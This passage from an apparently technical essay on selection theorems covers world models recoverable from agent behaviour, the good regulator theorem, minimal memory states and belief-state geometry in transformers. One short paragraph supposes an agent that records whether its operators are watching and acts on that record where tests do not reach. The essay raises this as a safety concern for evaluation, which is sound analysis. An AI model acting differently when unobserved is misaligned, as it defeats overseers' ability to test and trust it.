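Researchers mostly found structure by inspecting trained networks, although they should be able to derive it without doing so if performance forces networks to share it. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn the exact Chinese remainder theorem when the modulus has suitable factors. They found that networks often learned only one frequency that fitted the theorem, along with others that didn't, and that the units looked much the same for both kinds of frequency. They then broadened their hypothesis to approximate cosets.

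The closest thing to a prediction is a theorem that Depen Morwani and others published in 2024. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the theorem covers networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. If such a network maximises its margin (the lead of the right answer over the wrong ones), it must use the structure that Chughtai and colleagues reported. For modular addition, it must use every frequency, so all 29 when p = 59. This is a structural selection theorem, but it assumes a specific architecture and a much stronger condition than accuracy. Transformers with trainable embeddings do not meet these assumptions, and they typically learn three to seven frequencies.

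Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, derive the circle from the symmetry of the task and from *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights during training. They compare the circle with the arrangement that separates all the answers as widely as possible. For p = 97, that arrangement needs 96 dimensions and the circle needs two. In their worked example, the circle raises training loss by 0.236 but reduces the measure of weight size from 96.5 to 13.9, so its total loss, including the penalty, is lower when the penalty coefficient is above roughly 0.003. This explains why training might produce a circle rather than another equally accurate solution. However, Tan and colleagues rely on the observation that the final layer settles into a plane rather than deriving it, and their analysis gives a single circle, whereas Zhong's networks combined several.

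A description that covers both Clock and Pizza may also be too general to be very informative. Any network that places the two inputs on circles and ends with the right answer on a third has computed a map from a torus to a circle, so at that level the shared algorithm is little more than a restatement of the task. The more specific claims can be tested. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues predict a disc or a torus in the first layer and rule out the Clock's circle, and the approximate remainder account predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus.

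An engineer could not use either to predict what happens after removing all but one circle. In that case, Zhong's constant-attention network failed on pairs with particular differences, while the ordinary network did not. The Pizza and Clock formulas predict this contrast, but the statement that both networks map a torus to a circle does not.

### Do harder tasks have fewer solutions?

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue against looking for convergence on simple tasks. Their *contravariance principle* is that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it. They define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories constrains a network much more than telling two shapes apart on a grey background, so networks that succeed at it should have more in common.

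They use the principle to explain why networks trained only to recognise objects can predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex. In the best-known case, from 2014, such a network predicted 48.5% of the variance in the activity of individual neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys. Models without that training predicted about half as much, according to Elber-Dorozko in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*.

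Cao and Yamins acknowledge that the principle is a tautology. It implies that a harder task has no more solutions than an easier one, but not that the harder task's solutions are alike. Sorting lists of any length is harder, in their sense, than sorting lists of ten numbers, because every program that can do the first can also do the second. Yet bubblesort and quicksort both sort lists of any length. The definition also leaves most pairs of tasks unranked. For example, neither image classification nor modular addition is harder than the other, because a solution to one doesn't solve the other. Cao and Yamins present their approach as a heuristic and do not claim that any task has a unique solution.

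Elber-Dorozko objects that a brain and a network can perform the same task without having faced the same constraints. A network trained only to tell zebras from tigers might just check for black and white, while people use a visual system that also has to distinguish zebras from chessboards and zebra crossings. A correlation with brain activity also doesn't establish which computation the brain performs. When two researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor running video games, the results misleadingly suggested that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

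In 2024, Minyoung Huh and others proposed a related idea for AI models, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and learn more tasks. Nayebi derives a limited form of convergence, for agents' memory states, from a premise about regret. Even if representations converge, the algorithms that use them might still differ. Zhong's two networks both represented the numbers as points on circles, and the dispute has been about the computation that followed.

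Modular addition is a poor basis for predicting that large models will differ widely. Cao and Yamins warn that a reduced version of a task may have many spurious solutions that the full version would rule out. Zhong's networks were trained only on modular addition, so no other task restricted how they could add.

Modular addition is just as poor a basis for predicting that large models will learn the same mechanism. Tan's derivation of the circle depends on a perfect symmetry that few tasks have. Researchers also knew the relevant mathematics in advance and could check every input, which made a common structure much easier to recognise than it would be in a language model. Even within modular addition, circular embeddings were less common in deeper transformers than in one-layer ones. A large model might also have room for several methods at once, as some of Zhong's small networks seemed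 to.

A selection theorem can avoid relying on a loose notion of difficulty by requiring success at many tasks in the same environment. Each added task can only remove candidates, so the requirement becomes harder in Cao and Yamins's sense. One can then try to prove that every remaining agent must contain a model of that environment.

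## World models that can be recovered from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* proves, as its main theorem, that if an agent succeeds at a large set of goals in one environment, the agent's policy alone is enough to work out how that environment responds to each action, to within a stated error.

### What the theorem assumes and proves

The environment is a *controlled Markov process* with finitely many states and at least two actions. The probability of moving to a particular next state depends only on the current state and the action, and doesn't change over time. The agent sees the exact state and chooses actions without randomness. Every state must be reachable from every other, so the theorem doesn't cover environments in which an agent can break something beyond repair.

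The agent receives a goal as an input, much as a robot receives an instruction. The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. "Clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger" has three sub-goals, so its *goal depth* is 3. If the robot may clean the rooms in either order, the goal allows two sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence, which is still 3.

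For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must satisfy the regret condition given earlier, with δ as the permitted shortfall. Richens and colleagues call δ the *failure rate*. Write P for the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The policy then determines an estimate of P that satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

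For P = 0.5, a failure rate of δ = 0.1 and a depth of n = 51, the error is at most about 0.105. Increasing the depth to 201 halves this bound. Increasing the failure rate to 0.5 at depth 51 raises the bound only to about 0.141. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, a depth of 451 brings the bound back to about 0.105.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error bound at δ = 0.1 and n = 51 is 0.021, about twice P, so the estimate can be zero for an accident that happens 1% of the time.

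### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot works near a sticking door that opens on 70% of pushes. The robot can meet its goal in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then push the door ten times, with the door opening at most k times, or it can press a green button and then push ten times, with the door opening more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so the best it can do is pick the likelier outcome, and the button it presses shows which one it picked.

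The number of openings follows a binomial distribution. The probability is 0.65 for more than six openings and 0.38 for more than seven. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than k" for every k up to 6 and on "at most k" from 7 onwards. Dividing the switching point by the number of pushes gives an estimate of 7/10. This happens to be exact, but any probability of opening between about 0.65 and 0.74 would have produced the same switch.

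An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. Betting the wrong way loses the robot 46% of its best possible chance at k = 6 and 38% at k = 7, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must still switch at 7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8. Neither agent could bet the wrong way at k = 5, where it would lose 82%.

How often the door opens is the only feature of the environment that affects these choices, because the robot can always find its way back to the door and the goal sets no time limit. Repeating the questions for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the button adds one to the total. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, and the depth of 51 used above corresponds to 25 pushes. The theorem assumes success at every goal up to depth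 n, but the proof uses only these bets.

A bet as simple to state as "at most six openings in ten pushes" covers 848 different sequences of results. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that goals with just two sequences are enough. For example, the robot could choose between betting on three openings in a row and betting on a single failure. With P = 0.7, three openings have a probability of 0.343 and one failure has a probability of 0.3, so a perfect agent bets on the openings. Four openings in a row have a probability of only 0.24, so if offered four instead of three, the agent bets on the failure. These two choices place P between 0.68 and 0.72. For failure rates below one half, the error of this method shrinks as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n in the bound above.

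### Agents that need to know less

The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern the next state. To open the door at once, a robot only has to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. It pushes whether the probabilities for pushing and pulling are 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8. Its policy is also compatible with an environment where every action has the same effect, because no choice is wrong there. The door could open with any probability from 0 to 1 in such an environment, so the policy puts no limit on that probability.

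An agent with one long-term objective lies somewhere in between. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that maximises a single reward, which depends on the state and adds up over time. They start from complete ignorance about the environment, with every set of transition probabilities equally likely, and ask how much someone learns from being told the best policy. The answer is

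$$I = |S| \log_2 |A| \text{ bits}$$

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. It is the same for any reward that isn't constant, and for discounted, finite-time and average reward.

The proof uses a symmetry in how actions are labelled. Swapping the labels of two actions in one state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so every policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 5^20 policies, or about 95 trillion, and learning which one is best conveys about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so knowing the best policy leaves nearly everything about the environment undetermined.

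Writing down the policy as a list of 20 actions also takes exactly this much information, so an agent could satisfy the result with only that list. Harwood and colleagues therefore make no claim about the form of an internal model, and their result covers only perfectly optimal agents without memory or randomness.

Calling such a list a model has a precedent. In the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which Wentworth repaired, a controller's rule for turning states into actions counts as a model of the system. Richens and colleagues object that, by this standard, a controller that takes the same action in every state would also have a model. Their own definition requires numbers from which one can predict what each action does, and it takes many goals to determine those numbers.

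### Why different mechanisms give the same model

The procedure for recovering the model has only the policy as its input. Write f for this procedure. In a case of equal-behaviour multiplicity, agents A and B have the same policy, so

$$\pi_A = \pi_B \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(\pi_A) = f(\pi_B)$$

Agent A might plan each route on an explicit map while agent B looks up every action in a large table, yet the world models recovered from their behaviour are identical.

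The theorem also limits how far apart two agents with different policies can be. Suppose both meet its condition in the same environment, and let ε be the error bound for some transition. Then

$$|\hat{P}_A - \hat{P}_B| \le |\hat{P}_A - P| + |P - \hat{P}_B| \le 2\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.105, the two estimates differ by at most 0.21. The performance condition covers the bets from which the world model is recovered, so two agents that meet it cannot differ much on those bets. McCoy's BERT runs had no comparable limit, because their MNLI scores did not determine their behaviour on HANS.

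Mechanism multiplicity therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but we can't use the recovered model to tell the planner from the table. Richens and colleagues say they prove the existence of "a world model encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use". Under the earlier distinction, their result is a behavioural selection theorem.

The network produces the policy, so it must contain whatever information the policy contains. However, recovering a single probability takes a series of separate questions, each with a different goal. The proof does not require the network to represent that probability at any one moment or to store it in one place. The information also need not be coherent. The procedure estimates the probability of each outcome separately, so the estimates for all the outcomes of one action need not add up to 1.

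### Changed environments

An earlier theorem keeps the agent's objective fixed and changes the environment instead. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the environment as a graph of variables with arrows from causes to effects. An *intervention* changes a variable from outside, for instance by fixing its value. The agent makes a single decision, and its regret is a loss of expected utility.

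If an agent has the best decision rule for every intervention in a broad class, including random mixtures of them, then for almost all environments its rules determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but not its average. If the agent has some regret, weak causal links may go undetected, and the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret while the regret is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find rules with low regret.

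This proof also uses a switching point. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 20%. An experimenter leaves the weather alone with probability q and otherwise forces it to stay dry. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella at q = 0.5, then half the natural chance of rain must be 20%, so the natural chance is 40%. The experimenter can then work backwards to the causes of rain, one variable at a time.

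In this set-up the agent has to be told which intervention has taken place. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* objects that real agents have to notice changes through their senses. One of the theorem's authors replied in the comments that adapting to an unannounced change is strictly harder, so any agent that manages it must also have learned the causal model. That is correct, but fewer agents will then meet the theorem's regret condition. For example, an agent that can't tell whether someone is controlling the weather won't carry its umbrella on the right days, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

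The same post argues that "world model" is a misleading name for what the proof recovers. The graph consists of the variables the experimenter chose to ask about, whereas an agent's own model would have its own categories. An experimenter could ask the same person about salt and blood pressure, or about diet and life expectancy, and recover two different graphs, neither of which has to correspond to a part of the person's mind.

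The 2024 theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. That is reasonable for an image classifier, but not for a robot that moves objects. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version without this assumption and applied it to tasks with a series of decisions.

Adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose pressing a switch turns on a lamp and lights up a wall in the same time step. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can plan perfectly for any goal about the lamp and the wall without knowing which of them lights the other. It would need to know this if someone covered the lamp. Richens and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that the model recovered from many goals can leave out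 causal relations that an agent would need in a changed environment.

### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. Cifuentes removed both assumptions, but the resulting error bound is looser. For P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 51, the bound rises from 0.105 to 0.189.

The failure rate must now be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to decide every bet achieves its goal exactly half the time. Since the best possible chance is at most 1, this agent's failure rate is at most 0.5 on every bet, yet its choices don't depend on what the door does. An agent that can't randomise has to commit to a choice, which is why the original theorem gives a bound for any failure rate below 1.

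The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it ten times, without ever noticing. Its only real decision is which bet to pick at the start, and it needs to know the probability to make that choice.

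Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred instead to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false, Cifuentes adds. The extension is therefore weak evidence about agents that have to act on incomplete information. It also shows that the original proof relies on little of the agent's skill, since the estimate doesn't use the agent's navigation.

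### Do trained agents meet the condition?

All of this applies only to agents that perform well enough on enough goals. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and then recovered a model from each agent's choices.

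With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. Agents with more training could also handle deeper goals. The error fell roughly as n to the power −1/2, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which made its worst-case failure rate 1, and the theorem gives no guarantee at that rate. The procedure can therefore work well even when the conditions of the proof are not met.

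However, each of these agents learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it, even though the procedure used only the agents' choices. The experiment therefore shows that one can recover a model from an agent designed to plan with one, but it doesn't test whether training produces a model in agents without that design. For the agents with the most training, increasing the goal depth from 100 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.032 to 0.031, probably because the remaining error was in the agents' own models.

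*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that complete failures of the condition are unavoidable for a large class of agents. If an agent is less than optimal, doesn't randomise, and responds only to its goal and the current state, then for every failure rate below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, at which it does worse than that rate permits. Small errors compound over long sequences. An agent that does each of 100 independent sub-goals 99% as well as possible completes the whole sequence only 37% as well as possible.

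For the agents that Lu and colleagues consider, no fixed failure rate holds at every goal depth, so using deeper goals can't drive the model's error to zero unless the agent is already optimal. This undermines one reading of the 2025 theorem's bound, that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an almost perfect model if it can handle deep enough goals. The theorem can still be informative at moderate depths.

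Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time instead of requiring success everywhere, because an agent might have an accurate model of how a door works but no model of what happens in a corridor it never uses. Their bets are on whether a transition will happen exactly r or exactly r + 1 times. For transitions that pass the check, their bound shrinks as 1/n when the failure rate is small. In one comparison at n = 100, it was 0.67 percentage points, against 5.31 for the 2025 bound.

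They also tried this in a maze with 625 cells. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent behaved erratically and often went round in circles. But the check requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, so it is a way to audit an agent in a known environment rather than to learn about an unknown one. A transition passes only if that probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply, so part of the accuracy comes from this selection.

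Researchers have to establish performance separately, because the recovery procedure returns a model whether or not the agent performs well. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent falls well short of the required performance on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be good enough. Someone who sees only the agent's choices therefore can't tell a competent agent from one that acts sensibly on wrong beliefs. An agent may also know its environment well but plan badly, in which case it fails the performance condition despite having a model.

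This complicates one use that Richens and colleagues suggest, extracting models from agents that understand their environment better than their supervisors do. Calculating the failure rate normally requires knowing the best possible chance of success, and therefore the environment. The bets about the door are an exception. One of the two outcomes always has at least an even chance, so an agent that wins every bet at least half the time has a failure rate of at most 0.5. But to measure this, a tester has to watch the robot push the door ten times per attempt, and could instead count how often the door opens. Supervisors who can't run such tests would have to assume that an agent's competence at other goals extends to these bets.

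It is still unknown whether trained networks meet the condition over enough goals. Some networks can follow goals written in the theorem's formal language, but neither experiment used one. The 20-state agents failed the worst-case condition, yet the models recovered from them were still accurate on average. This suggests that average regret, the premise of Nayebi's theorems, is the more realistic condition. Those theorems also cover agents that can't see the full state and have to remember what they have observed.

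## Memory states fixed up to relabelling

An agent that can't see the full state of its environment needs memory, because it has to act partly on what it observed earlier. Nayebi proves that capable agents must remember certain distinctions and that, under further conditions, two agents' memory states match exactly apart from how each agent labels them. Such a proof can establish facts about an agent's internals because it starts from an assumption about them. The good regulator theorem of 1970 makes no such assumption, and it proves much less than its title suggests.

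### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) studies a regulator that responds to the state of a system to control an outcome. The system might be a river that is high or low, the regulator a sluice gate that opens or closes, and the outcome a wet or dry field. The field gets wet only if the gate is open while the river is high.

They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that the outcome has the lowest possible entropy. Suppose the river is high a third of the time and the gate is open half of that time. The field is then wet one time in six, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Closing the gate whenever the river is high lowers the entropy to zero. The proof generalises this step. If a regulator's actions in one state of the system led to different outcomes, favouring the outcome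 that is more common overall would lower the entropy. So all the actions that an optimal regulator might take in a given state have the same outcome, and it can always use just one of them.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state. They call such a regulator a model of the system. They concede that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, but describe these as unnecessarily complex. An example is a gate that opens or closes at random whenever the river is low.

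A gate that never opens also keeps the field dry. Its position is trivially a function of the river's state, so it counts as a model of the river, although nobody could learn anything about the river by watching it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* raises this objection and treats the result as a theorem about entropy rather than about models. Predictability is also an odd measure of success, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F would score well. The regulator also sees the system's state directly, so it has nothing to remember.

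Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that artificial life researchers have built many agents that perform tasks with apparently no model. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors. These beliefs may be trivial, because the theorem covers every successful regulator, including the closed gate. The beliefs also depend partly on the observer's choices, so two observers can attribute different beliefs to the same agent.

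### Memory before the task

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth repairs the theorem by giving the regulator a memory. The regulator first receives an observation and keeps only a summary of it. It later learns which task it faces and must then act using only the summary and the task.

Suppose someone looks at the sky in the morning and is offered a bet that afternoon on whether it will rain that night. A clear sky or a thin haze means a 10% chance of rain, a grey sky means 40%, and a black sky means 70%. If every bet is at even odds, they only need to remember whether the sky was black. But the offer might instead be a ticket that costs 25 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. The ticket is worth buying at 40% but not at 10%, so their memory must also distinguish grey skies from clear or hazy ones.

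Wentworth assumes that the possible tasks are rich enough for every difference in probability to change the best choice in at least one of them. An optimal regulator's memory must then separate any two observations that imply different probabilities. He also assumes that it stores no more information than it needs, so it merges the clear sky with the haze. Together these give

$$M(x) = M(x') \iff P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x')$$

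where M(x) is the memory after observation x, and P(S | x) is the probability of each state of the system given x. The memory therefore holds exactly the information about how likely each state is, and nothing else about the observation.

The labels are still arbitrary, so the agent could store the three kinds of sky as 1, 2 and 3 or as 3, 1 and 2. The same labels would also work in a wetter region, where those skies meant a 30%, 60% and 90% chance of rain. The percentages therefore cannot be worked out from the memory without also knowing which bets the agent accepts in each state.

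Wentworth later described this bottleneck as "somewhat-artificial" and noted that the theorem includes no selection process. The theorem gives no reason to expect training to produce a memory that stores as little as possible, and it also requires perfect decisions.

### Nayebi's memory theorem

Nayebi assumes low average regret instead of perfect decisions. The agent sees only observations, and its *history* is everything it has observed and done so far. A *test* is a series of actions and an event in the observations that follow, such as "press the switch twice and see a light both times". The agent bets for or against the event, and the bet has no effect on the environment. Its memory is any summary of the history that determines how it bets.

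Suppose an event has a probability of 75% after one history and 25% after another, and an agent can bet for or against it. The best possible chance of winning is 75% in both cases. A wrong bet wins 25% of the time, which is a regret of 1 − 0.25/0.75, or two thirds. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories has to bet the same way after each, so its regret averages one third whatever it does. If it always bets for the event, its regret is zero after the first history and two thirds after the second. If it tosses a coin, its regret is one third after each.

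The theorem extends this to a whole population of histories and tests. A tester draws pairs of histories that end in the same observation, along with a test for each pair. Let γ be the smallest distance from one half at which a probability counts as confident. Let q be the probability that the agent's memory merges the two histories of a pair while the test calls for confident bets in opposite directions. The average regret is then at least

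$$q \cdot \frac{c(\gamma)}{2}, \qquad \text{where } c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

For γ = 0.25, c(γ) is two thirds, so an agent with q = 0.3 has an average regret of at least 0.1. Conversely, if an agent's average regret is 0.02, then q is at most 0.06.

Bets at even odds show only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi illustrates this with an environment that will produce either an endless run of 0s or an endless run of 1s, whatever the agent does. If 0s are more likely, the best bet on any event before the run begins is the one that would win if the run were all 0s. An agent that gives 0s a 60% probability therefore bets the same way on every test as one that gives them 90%.

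To estimate the event's probability itself, the tester can offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeat this for a range of lotteries. The share of lotteries that the agent turns down is the estimate. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). Ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01 give a typical error of at most 0.15. This is the hidden-state counterpart of recovering transition probabilities from behaviour.

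### Three ways to remember a count

A lamp behind a screen is initially off, and each click of a button switches it between on and off. An agent hears the clicks and later bets on whether the lamp is on. To do this, it only needs to know whether the number of clicks was even. Agent A stores even as 0 and odd as 1, agent B does the opposite, and agent C stores the whole count.

| Clicks heard | Lamp | A's memory | B's memory | C's memory |
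|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | off | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | on | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | off | 0 | 1 | 4 |

B's memory is always 1 minus A's, so each is an *invertible recoding* of the other, meaning a relabelling that can be undone. C's memory also determines A's, which is the remainder when C's count is divided by 2. But A's memory doesn't determine C's, because a 0 could stand for 0, 2 or 4 clicks.

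All three agents bet perfectly, and they satisfy the memory theorem because none merges an odd count with an even one. But C keeps counts of 2 and 4 apart, although every bet about the lamp is the same after both. Nayebi calls a memory *minimal* if it never separates histories that require the same confident bets on every test, so only A and B have minimal memories.

The corollary is that if two agents' regret tends to zero on the same tests, and both have minimal memories, then

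$$M_1 = \varphi(M_2), \qquad M_2 = \psi(M_1)$$

for some functions φ and ψ. The proof goes through the list of confident bets that each history calls for. Low regret means that each memory determines this list, and minimality means that the list determines each memory. One can therefore get from either memory to the list and from there to the other memory.

This further assumes that whenever two histories call for different lists of confident bets, some test calls for confident bets in opposite directions. The assumption fails if the lamp is 75% likely to be on after one history and 50% after another, and no other test separates them. The result covers only the histories that the tester compares.

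The corollary determines how agents group their histories but places few constraints on the mechanism. For instance, A might flip a stored digit at each click while B looks up its next state in a table. The corollary also does not limit how complicated the recoding may be.

Another of Nayebi's corollaries concerns tests that fall into separate blocks, such as bets about the lamp and bets about whether a door is locked. An agent with low regret can't merge histories that call for opposite confident bets in either block. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but it doesn't imply that the agent has separate modules, because a single number from 0 to 3 can record both the lamp and the lock.

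### Causal states

Computational mechanics, a theory of the structure that prediction requires, gives a similar result without a list of bets. James Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* uses it to reinterpret Conant and Ashby's article. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they imply the same probabilities for every possible future. Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield showed in 2001 that an optimal predictor has to distinguish all the causal states, and that they are the unique minimal set of states sufficient for optimal prediction. As in Nayebi's corollary, the set is unique only up to relabelling.

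*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random digit comes next. One who sees 1 then 0 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both should give 0 and 1 even odds for the next digit, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that merged these two pasts would predict the next digit equally well but the following one less accurately.

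This explains why a network trained only to predict the next symbol has to store more information than that prediction requires. At each point, an ideal observer has a *belief state*, a probability for each hidden state of the process. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and looked for these points in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

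In one process, the belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. A linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal closely, and the match improved over training. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point. A second process generates two random digits and then their XOR. Many of its 36 belief states imply the same odds for the next digit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states well (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-digit predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). For this process, the researchers found the geometry only when they combined the activations of all layers.

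However, a transformer can perform well without representing the belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one with hand-chosen weights that solves the XOR process perfectly without doing so. The linear form found in trained networks is therefore a fact about training. The argument for causal states is also less direct for transformers than for recurrent networks, because a transformer can access earlier symbols, whereas a recurrent network carries its past forward in one internal state.

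*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found similar structure in six open language models that nobody had trained on these processes. The researchers prompted the models with long strings of letters from 40 processes, chosen partly because the models could predict them well. For each model and process, a linear map from the best layer recovered between 83% and 99% of the variance in the belief states. Moving the activations to the position of a different belief shifted the model's predictions towards those implied by that belief, while moving them to a random belief did not. The effect could come from the part of the belief that determines the next letter, so it is unclear whether the models use the rest.

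There is less evidence from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for such shapes in a pretrained language model. Only one candidate passed both a predictive and a causal test.

### Does training produce minimal memory?

Wentworth's theorem and Nayebi's corollary both assume minimality rather than deriving it from training. The usual training loss penalises wrong predictions but not storing unnecessary information. Weight decay penalises large weights, not the amount of information stored. In the lamp example, training puts no more pressure on C than on A to change its memory unless storage is limited or counting causes mistakes.

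Taken literally, the premise almost certainly fails for neural networks. A network's activations are long lists of decimals, and two histories rarely produce exactly the same list. If the memory is the full list, the network merges almost no histories, so it satisfies the memory theorem trivially and is almost never minimal. A transformer whose context still contains its whole history also satisfies the theorem trivially. To apply these results, researchers have to decide which differences in activations are too small to count or have no effect on behaviour.

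The language model experiments provide some indirect evidence. Balcells and colleagues also took the activations that one process produced and tried to recover the beliefs that a related process would have implied for the same letters. They recovered these beliefs notably better from the activations than a linear map could from the first process's true beliefs. The activations therefore seem to contain more than the relevant belief state, although some of the additional information could be a nonlinear function of the same belief.

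Networks can also store too little information. Shai and colleagues expect the belief states of natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model could hold them only in compressed form. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites a warning that models can pass standard tests for a world model and still track the state incoherently. The warning is based on tests derived from the older Myhill–Nerode theorem, which groups strings by their allowed continuations. Such models may still have low regret, because the memory theorem requires only distinctions that affect confident bets on the tests.

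Nayebi uses minimality only to show that the list of confident bets determines each memory. Without it, two agents with vanishing regret still have memories that each determine the same list, provided the tests meet the further assumption above. A's memory and C's both reveal whether the lamp is on. But we don't know what else an agent stores. If the task changes to betting on whether there were more than three clicks, C can answer at once, but A has lost the information.

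The extra contents could matter for safety. An agent might record whether its operators are watching, even though no tested bet depends on it, and then act on that record in an untested situation. Minimality would rule this out, but low regret on the tests does not. Adding tests only requires the agent to make more distinctions, and no number of tests would show that it makes no others.

As with the bound for comparison sorts, a conclusion about structure needs a premise about structure. The tests alone determine only which distinctions an agent's memory must preserve, but if we also assume the memory is minimal, they determine its states up to relabelling. Performance can't establish minimality, since A and C bet identically, so the evidence for it has to come from how training works or from looking inside the network.

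## How much "contains a world model" says

Because of mechanism multiplicity, selection theorems reach only abstract conclusions, such as that an observer can recover transition probabilities from behaviour, or that memory states are fixed up to relabelling. But under a sufficiently abstract notion of a world model, even a rock has one. "Contains a world model" can stand for several claims, and whether it is informative depends on which one is meant.

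### Four claims about a map

Suppose a network directs taxis around a town. Someone who says it contains a map of the town could mean any of the following.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Proved necessary for capable agents? |
|---|---|---|
| An observer can work out the map from the network's behaviour | Its choices across many goals | Yes, given low regret on enough multi-step goals |
| An observer can decode the map from its activations | A decoder that works on new inputs | Only that memory must preserve certain distinctions, in some form |
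| Changing the internal map changes the routes to match | Edits to the activations and a check of the new routes | No |
| The network plans with the map | Signs that it predicts and compares routes | No |

The recovery theorem establishes only the claim about behaviour. The network must contain the same information, but perhaps not in a form that a simple decoder can read. Nayebi's memory theorem is about internal states, but it doesn't limit how complicated the decoder may have to be.

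No theorem about behaviour alone could establish the claim about edits, because networks that behave alike can respond differently to changes inside them, as the two skull networks did.

The stronger claims don't always imply the weaker ones. A decoder could find an accurate map in an agent that plans badly, even though we couldn't infer the map from the agent's routes.

The term "world model" is also ambiguous because it can mean a model of the current state or of the transitions between states. Researchers who decode activations usually look for the current state, such as the taxi's location, while the recovery theorem is about transitions, such as where a left turn leads. An observer who can decode the location at every moment may still not know whether the network represents the streets.

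### Finding a computation in anything

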